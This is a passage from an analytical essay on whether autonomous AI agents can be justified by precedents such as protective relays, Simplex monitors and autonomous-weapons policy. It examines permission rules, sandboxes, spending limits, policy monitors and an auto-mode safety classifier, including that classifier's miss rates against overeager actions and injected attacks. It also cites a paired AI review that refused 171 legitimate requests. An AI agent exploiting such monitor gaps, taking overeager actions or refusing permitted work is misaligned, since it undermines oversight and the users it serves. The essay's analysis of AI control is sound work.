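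*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains two of the standard's main ideas as they stood during its revision. The guard has to meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed, so designers can't protect a critical function with a casually built monitor. For every condition in which the complex function operates, designers must also provide a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe, or rule out operating in that condition.

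One of their examples is a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center. If the drone leaves its permitted area, a monitor ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. The monitor needs only the drone's position and a map, however complicated the rest of the software is.

### What is different about software agents

An agent that works with files and emails has no speed or altitude for a monitor to measure. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI advice in industrial settings, follows Simplex in treating a capable AI component as untrusted, but states that it doesn't inherit Simplex's formal guarantees. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls applying such principles to language-model agents "non-trivial" and describes how to do so as an open question.

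Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that nobody can list an agent's possible failures at design time. They also think that no single check is enough, because the facts needed to judge an action become available at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock. A check on the plan can reveal that the robot would disturb someone's rest period. But a closure of Room 15 for a clinical procedure only becomes known on the day, and excessive speed can only be detected while the robot is moving.

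Each extra stage can also fail. If each of three checks works with 99% probability, the chance that all three work could be as low as:

1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 97%

Bensalem and his co-authors hold that three layers are strictly necessary. That seems too strong for an agent without a body, which has no movement to control. But the difference between checking a plan and checking the world still matters. For example, a user may approve deleting an old branch in the morning, and a colleague may start using that branch before the agent deletes it.

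### Permissions, sandboxes and spending limits

Permission rules allow or forbid particular tools, commands or files without judging the agent's task. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids something applies in every mode. Anthropic recommends such a rule to anyone who wants a "hard guarantee", because a limit that a user states only in conversation can be lost when the software condenses a long session.

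But many of the limits people want don't fit into a permission rule. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which permission rules don't cover. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) checked how many of the security instructions that users write for the agent in plain language had a matching built-in control. A classifier found a match for 16.6%, but the human reference labels supported only about a third of those matches, so the real share is probably much lower.

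A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. An agent that misunderstands its task still can't delete a payroll database outside its sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and many useful tasks need network access.

A spending limit is probably the guard most like a relay. It compares one number with a threshold that a person chose, and its only response is to refuse the payment. It still has to measure the right number. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000 and spend at the same moment. Suppose they have already spent $70,000 and each wants to spend another $20,000. Each checks the budget, finds enough left, and pays, which brings the total to $110,000.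 A single checker that saw both requests would have approved only one.

Fixed rules can also cover the order of an agent's actions. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) turns the written policies for tasks such as airline customer service into logical formulas. Under one formula, an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking it and finding that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. A language model drafted the formulas, and the researchers compared them with the policy clause by clause and added what was missing.

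Their system has the agent write a plan before acting, and a proof-checking program looks for any path through the plan that would break a rule. If it finds one, the agent must repair the plan. A monitor then checks each action against the formulas, in case the agent departs from the plan or the proof was incomplete. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent can use the plan to find an alternative. This is the closest any of these guards comes to Simplex's backup controller, although the agent still chooses its next action.

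On 207 tasks, the guarded agents never broke a formalised rule, while at most 93% of runs complied under the other methods tested. They also completed about 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternative, so the guard didn't make them less useful in this test. The result applies where people can express a written policy as conditions on the agent's actions. An agent could follow every airline rule and still cancel the wrong passenger's trip because it misunderstood the request.

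### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces a user's approval of each action with an automatic check, combines fixed rules with a learned classifier. Each action goes through the same steps, and the first that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can forbid an action, allow it or require a question to the user. Auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would allow almost any program to run.
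2. The agent may read files and edit those in its project folder without further checks, apart from a few protected ones. Programmers can usually review and undo such edits.
3. A second language model, the classifier, judges nearly everything else, including most commands, web requests and work that the agent passes to other agents.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has requested. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also leaves out the web pages and files the agent has read, because they may contain hostile instructions. The classifier's instructions list actions to block by default, such as mass deletions in cloud storage and sending sensitive data outside the company.

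If the classifier returns no verdict, perhaps because a request timed out, the action doesn't run. This follows the same principle as a reactor's control rods, which drop when the power fails.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, pause auto mode and return the decision to the user. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, a run with no user present ended when it reached this limit. By November, Anthropic had changed this so that the agent continues, though the blocked action still doesn't happen. A few false alarms no longer end an overnight job, but the change also removes a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, which was part of the reason Anthropic introduced the limit.

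In March, Anthropic published these error rates for the classifier, which first makes a quick decision and then reconsiders only the actions it has flagged:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the false alarms but also lets through more overeager actions. In 10,000 actions, of which 10 are overeager, it would avoid about 810 needless blocks and miss about one more overeager action. That is worthwhile if the missed action does less harm than roughly 800 unnecessary retries, which is much less likely for the high-stakes production changes that Anthropic advises users to review themselves.

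A sample of 52 is small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. A check with a miss rate of 17% would not meet even safety integrity level 1, whose limit is 10%.

Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. In August, Anthropic reported that it had strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting, and that the classifier's miss rate on these attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen, catching about half of those it had previously missed, though it now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the result doesn't show that the 17% miss rate for overeager actions has fallen too.

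In another outside test, Trajectory Labs used instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. The models' own resistance accounts for most of this result, so the test provides little evidence of how much the guard adds.

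### Guards that exercise judgment

These guards differ most in how much anyone can establish about them beforehand:

| Guard | What it depends on | Can people check its decisions beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | A total in dollars | Yes |
| Permission rule | The name of a tool, command or file | Yes |
| Sandbox | Which files and addresses are within reach | Yes, if someone has configured it correctly |
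| Monitor for written policies | The record of the agent's actions | Yes, for the rules that people managed to formalise |
| Learned classifier | Whether an action is dangerous and the user agreed to it | No, only by testing samples |

The first four guards resemble protective automation fairly closely, because someone chose the limit and the response is always the same. They can still be set badly, as relays can.

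The learned classifier has a narrower job than the agent, but it still has to interpret what a user meant, the same open-ended question that made the agent hard to verify. Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarise Sha's 2001 finding that reliability depends less on diverse components than on a simple, reliable core. A second language model adds another check, but it is no simpler than the first.

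*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards respond to authorisation or only to actions that look risky. The guards judged each action, such as a refund, in four situations. The agent had valid permission in two of them and lacked it in the other two, for example because someone had withdrawn it. Two of the eight guards made the right decision in all 160 cases, while one built to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions.

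A good classifier can be very good at judging whether a user has permitted an action when the evidence is clear, but users of a coding agent seldom provide such evidence. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions so that it would stop mistaking vague requests for consent, but the drawbacks of every fix they found outweighed the benefits.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Jing and colleagues also tested models on 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control software. The best model was right 99.1% of the time and wrongly approved only one request. When a second model also had to approve each request, the pair avoided that mistake but refused 171 legitimate requests. Users who face that many refusals may switch the guard off, as one pilot predicted for Auto-GCAS.

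A guard could also ask the user when it is unsure. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) tested whether models would let an action run, ask the user or refuse. The best general models they tested, which have since been superseded, chose correctly about 70 to 73% of the time. Another model asked about only 3.7% of the actions it should have let run, but it let through more than 57% of those it should have asked about. A smaller model that Chen and colleagues trained for this task kept both errors low. Companies can also adjust how often it asks, so it could ask more often in a hospital than when someone is editing personal notes.

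Defenders of learned guards can accept all this and reply that an unverified guard can still be worth having. Anthropic argues that a classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip every check, but concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully read each command. There may be few such careful readers, given that paid testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

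This reply is convincing, within limits, but it rests on measured performance, like the case for driverless cars. It doesn't provide the kind of assurance that a relay or a Simplex monitor does. The classifier also lacks the advantage that Hobbs and colleagues described, because a new version of the agent may make kinds of mistakes that are new to the classifier, and someone then has to measure the miss rate again.

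The two kinds of guard work well together because a fixed limit can contain the classifier's mistakes. Suppose an agent can spend up to $500 a month on office supplies, and the classifier wrongly approves a printer that nobody requested. The company loses at most $500. No such cap applies when an agent changes a production database, so the outcome depends on whether the classifier or a person catches the mistake.

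## What an agent would need before the precedent applied

Relays, driverless taxis and trading software gained acceptance on different terms, so a company can't defend an unsupervised agent by citing them as a single precedent. It has to know which of their features the agent must share and which could be replaced by something that does the same job.

In this table, a feature is required if every machine accepted on sound grounds has it in some form. It is replaceable if some of those machines lack it and rely on something else.

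| Feature | Status | What can stand in for it |
|---|---|---|
| A real need to act without a person | Replaceable | Better results than supervision gives, or mistakes that cost little |
| A bounded set of actions | Required | Nothing, but the limit can be on place, time or money |
| A stated trigger or mandate | Required | Nothing, but either one will do |
| Reliability shown for stated operating conditions | Replaceable | A firm cap on the harm |
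| Wrong actions that are cheap or reversible | Helpful | Strong evidence of reliability |
| A guard independent of the agent | Replaceable | Verification of the machine itself |
| A named responsible party | Required | Nothing |
| A way to withdraw permission | Required | Nothing |

Nobody needs a driverless taxi the way a power grid needs relays, but the taxi's crash record makes a good case for it. Urgency alone does not justify autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. Such missiles take roughly half an hour to arrive, so there was little time to decide. But a mistaken counterattack would have been irreversible, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

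A mandate is a statement of what job a machine may do and where. "Carry passengers on these streets" is a mandate, while "disconnect the line when the current reaches this value" is a trigger. "Deal with whatever comes up" is neither, because nobody could show that an action had exceeded it.

An agent would need a responsible party and a way to withdraw permission, whatever other features it had, because those features can decay. A company may raise a spending limit for one busy week and forget to lower it, so someone must be responsible for noticing. Withdrawing permission must prevent the agent's next action, but it need not interrupt one already under way, as the seal-in circuits of a reactor show. This may require someone to revoke the agent's passwords, cancel its scheduled jobs and stop any other agents it has started, as well as close the program.

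### Trading reliability against harm

Reliability, cheap mistakes and guards can partly replace one another because all three reduce the same quantity:

Expected harm per year = *N* × *p* × *m* × *H*

Here *N* is the number of actions the agent takes in a year, *p* is the share that are wrong, *m* is the share of wrong actions that the guard misses, and *H* is the average harm from a wrong action that gets through. Without a guard, *m* is 1.

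Suppose an agent decides 20,000 refund requests a year and gets 2% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $30. The expected harm is $12,000 a year. Another agent makes 20,000 changes a year to a live database and gets only 0.1% wrong, but each mistake costs $50,000. Its expected harm is $1 million a year, although its error rate is twenty times lower. A guard that misses 17% of the mistakes would reduce this to $170,000.

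The formula has two weaknesses. If a guard misses the most harmful mistakes more often than the rest, multiplying by *m* makes it look better than it is. The formula also gives only an average, and a loss averaging $170,000 a year might be $1.7 million once a decade, which a small company might not survive. A firm cap on the worst single loss protects against this, even when nobody knows *p*, as is usual when an agent has just received a new task.

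### Four agents

The same checklist gives very different results for four agents that might run on the same language model:

| Feature | Pauses a failing release | Writes code in a sandbox | Alters a live customer database | Runs a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real need to act alone | Yes, at night | No | Rarely | No |
| Bounded actions | Yes, only one | Yes, by what it can reach | Barely | No |
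| Trigger or mandate | Yes | Yes | Often vague | Too broad to test |
| Shown reliability | Possible | Not needed inside | Possible for set tasks | No |
| Cheap or reversible mistakes | Usually | Yes, inside | Only with good backups | Often not |
| Independent guard | Yes | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Responsible party | Yes | Yes | Yes | In name |
| Permission can be withdrawn | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the changes remain | Yes, but the commitments remain |
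| **Does the precedent apply?** | Yes | Yes, until the code leaves | Not without tighter limits | No |

Companies often release new software to a small share of users first. An agent could watch the error reports and pause the release if something goes wrong. This matters at night, when the engineers are asleep and the release is still spreading. Engineers can configure the release system to accept only the "pause" command from the agent, and they can test the agent on records of good and bad past releases.

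A fixed threshold could catch some failures, but the agent might also recognise one that no one had thought to measure, such as a payment button that has vanished without causing any errors. Although this takes open-ended judgement, the agent can only pause a release, an action as narrow as a relay's. The remaining risk is that it pauses a release that users urgently need, such as a security fix. The company could require a person to confirm those pauses, or at least wake someone whenever one happens.

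The coding agent has no urgent reason to work alone, but it can do so without proof that it rarely makes mistakes, because a mistake in the sandbox destroys only a copy. Trading software is the nearest precedent, since a limit on losses makes its mistakes acceptable too. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that careful development of a fully autonomous agent may be justified in a closed environment that keeps its actions from affecting the outside world. But people want to use the code outside the sandbox, where the sandbox can't contain the damage from a mistake. The code therefore needs its own review and tests before a programmer adds it to a live product.

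The precedent does not cover the database agent as described, because one wrong command can alter every customer's record. Backups help, but staff may have shipped goods to the wrong addresses before anyone restores the data. Suppose the company lets the agent change only delivery addresses, one customer at a time, and at most 50 an hour. The database keeps each old address and blocks deletions. If the agent malfunctions for ten hours overnight, it can corrupt at most 500 of perhaps a million addresses, and staff can find and correct them from the log. The company could then audit a sample of the changes and compare the agent's error rate with that of its clerks. With those limits, the precedent would cover this one job.

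An agent told to run a business might set prices one day and negotiate a lease or dismiss an employee the next. A monthly budget doesn't limit every commitment the agent can make. A five-year lease at $4,000 a month fits within a $5,000 monthly limit but commits the company to $240,000. There is also no comparable set of past cases to test the agent on, since next year's business may sell something else. The owner is legally responsible but may have little idea what the agent is about to do. Shutting the agent down doesn't end the lease or the dismissed employee's legal claim.

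### How weapons policy turned precedents into conditions

Governments faced a similar task with weapons when they had to decide which features of existing missile defences to require in later systems. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. According to War on the Rocks, these reviews are in addition to the checks that all weapons go through. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, though many people believe it does.

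The directive's best-known exception exempts a weapon from the senior reviews if it meets all of these conditions:

- It defends an installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it.
- It intercepts attacks that are time-critical, or saturation attacks, which involve too many missiles or aircraft at once for people to handle.
- It selects and attacks only objects, never people.
- An operator supervises it.

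The exception closely describes the ship guns and air defences that forces already had. It requires several features from the checklist, so a weapon doesn't qualify just because it has to be fast. Weapons outside the exception can still be approved if their developers persuade the senior reviewers.

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive limited the exception to defending crewed installations and platforms. The 2023 version extends it to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and to defences located away from the installation they protect. Both additions are modest and, unlike the drift that researchers found in air defence, were decided on openly. Still, they show how a rule modelled on accepted machines can come to cover other machines.

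Other conditions in the directive would suit AI agents well. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets can require new senior reviews. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions off. However, the directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so an agent that attacked computer networks wouldn't be covered. Human Rights Watch (2023) also objects that officials can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", which is when the pressure to field an untested weapon is probably greatest.

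*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes how the American armed forces applied such limits before anyone wrote them down. The CAPTOR, fielded in 1979, was a mine that sat on the deep ocean floor and released a torpedo when it detected an enemy submarine. It chose its target without further human involvement. But it had protections that a mine on a footpath lacks: it ignored surface ships, there was no civilian traffic at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

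The military developed and successfully tested another weapon, LOCAAS, but never fielded it. LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers that matched its library of targets. Defence officials worried that the risk of hitting the wrong thing grew with the size of the area and the length of the search. Work, a former deputy defence secretary, notes that a radio link to an operator could have reduced the risk, but would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack. Human oversight could therefore have replaced a tighter limit on the search, but the military judged the drawbacks too great. Work presents this history as evidence of American caution, and the LOCAAS decision supports him, since the weapon worked and the military still gave it up.

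The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed stricter international rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and the scale of use. A company could limit an agent in the same four ways, by specifying which records it may change, for how long, in which systems and how many at a time.

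On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years on an international instrument covering lethal autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that they chose the word "elaborate" because some governments objected to "negotiate". Most wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were among those reluctant. The conference president expects the talks to determine which weapons the law should ban and which it should only regulate. Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down". After more than a decade of discussion, states have agreed to start writing conditions for autonomous weapons but not what those conditions should be, even though this task is much narrower than regulating agents that can do almost any office job.

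### Earning autonomy and certifying it

Several developers and governments now favour graduated autonomy for agents. At first, a person approves an agent's more consequential actions, and the company relaxes the approval requirements as the agent shows it is reliable. The system can tighten them automatically, for instance when it detects a security problem. A person still approves actions that are especially risky or hard to reverse.

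This is sensible, but a good record under supervision can mislead. If an agent makes 100 mistakes and its reviewers notice only 14, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, its record will show 14. Less attentive reviewers would therefore make an agent's record look better. Someone independent has to recheck a sample of the work before the company relaxes any controls. The record also covers only one version of the agent doing one kind of task.

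*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a more exact scale. Osogami is concerned with agents that could cause human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe, and he would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators would allow *T*. Suppose they already accept 20 actions and want 3,000 clean runs at each length before adding another. Reaching 1,000 actions would then take 980 extensions and nearly 3 million runs, which a popular agent could manage.

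Osogami prefers counting actions because the agent's surroundings are too complicated to observe fully, whereas its actions are easy to record. The scheme assumes that each action is harmless on its own because developers can find and exclude the harmful ones. That assumption is weak for an agent with access to a live database, which can delete a table in one action. Limiting the number of actions may help against long plans that nobody can follow, but developers would also need to limit what each action can do.

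*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body, which could be a government agency, non-profit or company, issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent involves its user at least as much as the stated level requires. The certifier would then run its own private tests.

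Each certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment. A developer that gave the agent a new tool for changing a database would have to renew the certificate, though a minor change could get a quicker review. The rule for modified weapons is much like this. Requiring renewal would prevent a company from getting a harmless agent certified and then expanding what it can do without further review.

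However, the certificate would show how much an agent involves its user, not whether it is safe. An agent could ask for approval exactly as certified and still propose terrible actions to a tired user. The essay's early ideas for measuring autonomy have a related problem. Testers would first run the agent alone and add human help only if it fell short of a chosen success rate. If that rate were 90%, an agent that reached it alone would count as fully autonomous, whatever it did in the attempts that failed. This measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but a company deciding on supervision also needs to know what happens when the agent fails.

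The two proposals would work better together. Graduated autonomy provides evidence of results, and certificates add an independent examiner and a fixed description of what the examiner tested. Neither offers a way to approve an agent for every task at once.

### The dilemma of generality

The examples suggest that the precedent applies to an agent only if a company restricts it so much that it no longer acts as a general-purpose agent, which is the central difficulty for the precedent argument.

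The sandboxed coding agent partly avoids this dilemma. The sandbox limits its effects rather than its methods, so it can attempt almost any programming task. The precedent therefore doesn't require an agent to follow a script. But a sandbox suits work that someone can inspect before using, and much of what people want from agents, such as booking a trip or answering a customer, affects the outside world immediately.

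Defenders of agents can reply that only the permissions need to be narrow, not the whole system. One person can hold both a pilot's licence and a driving licence. Similarly, a company could let one agent change addresses and approve small refunds, with separate limits and evidence for each task. It would add permissions as more evidence came in, and the agent might eventually do most of the office's work.

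This reply largely succeeds, and it is probably how careful companies will extend the use of agents. Its main problem is that permissions that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose an agent may read customers' emails, change delivery addresses and send free replacements for lost parcels. Each permission could pass its own tests, but a fraudster who knows a customer's order number could email the agent a new delivery address, report the parcel missing and receive the replacement. Ten permissions make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, not counting combinations of three or more.

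A company can reduce this problem by giving each task a separate copy of the agent with its own passwords, and by checking requests that pass between copies. This works because it turns one general system into several narrow ones. The precedent then supports each permission that someone has defined and tested, but not unsupervised action on the next request, which might fit none of them. Someone defending the argument from relays who accepts this limit still has a practical way to use agents widely, but can no longer claim that relays justify general autonomy.

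Defenders can also argue that generality has its own justification. That is a fair point, because autonomy could be justified even if the comparison with protective automation fails. Someone might let an agent act freely on a personal laptop because only their own files are at risk and they accept that risk. Consent is much harder to obtain when the agent handles other people's records or sends messages to strangers. An employer might instead compare the agent to a capable employee, a comparison that needs its own evidence. These arguments may succeed in particular cases, but they can't rely on the good reputation of protective machines.

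### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents should not be fully autonomous, even with the benefits taken into account. They considered 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency, and asked how an agent's benefits and risks change as people give up control. They found that greater autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, but also increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. They saw no clear benefit in removing human control entirely, and many foreseeable harms.

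They draw the line at agents that can write and run code beyond set constraints because of their argument about security. While developers control the code an agent can access, they can block categories of harm, such as those that require contacting third parties. An agent free to write its own code might create a route that nobody thought to block. Steps that look safe individually may also combine into something harmful. They therefore prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, and they treat the 1980 missile alarm as a warning about giving up that control.

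Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people should keep some control over artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work, if anyone builds it. They are responding to supporters of full autonomy, some of whom expect such a system to be fully autonomous by nature. Others hope that full autonomy would help scientists understand human intelligence, or that powerful AI could compensate for human error and irrationality.

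Adewumi and colleagues oppose AI that sets its own objectives without responsible oversight. They say their position won't expire, because some of their reasons don't depend on how good the technology is today. They name as opponents Liu and co-authors, who have proposed making AI fully autonomous, and Riesen, who has made a moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen doesn't explain how anyone would confirm that reliability.

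The definitions affect which of the four examples the objections cover. An agent that runs a business from one vague instruction could come to set its own objectives, and the objection from Adewumi and his co-authors would then apply if nobody oversaw it responsibly. The sandboxed agent writes and runs its own code but stays within constraints, so neither group has to oppose it. The database agent could wipe out a company's records even if it used only tools that people wrote. Risk plausibly rises with autonomy when all else is equal, but what an agent can access may matter more. Mitchell and her colleagues based their analysis on product descriptions, surveys, news articles and earlier research, so it identifies kinds of risk but doesn't measure how much each step towards autonomy adds.

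Semi-autonomy is also only as good as the control people actually exercise. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that can earn money once its user gives a simple approval. Its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

Withholding autonomy also has disadvantages, sometimes for people who don't make the decision. Mitchell and her colleagues themselves mention an agent that could help a blind person navigate busy staircases. It would be of little use if someone had to approve each instruction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* says that when information is too complex for users to follow, involving them may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

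According to Work, mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in the Afghanistan operations covered by one analysis, and human operators made most of those mistakes. If software could identify targets better, refusing to use it would lead to avoidable deaths. But a person could use that software and still decide whether to fire, so these figures support using the software more strongly than they support letting it attack on its own.

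In an office, too, withholding autonomy leaves the company with a supervised agent, so it loses only what an unsupervised agent would have done better. For a task such as refunds, the company could measure this loss by randomly assigning requests to a supervised or an unsupervised agent and comparing errors, delays and staff time.
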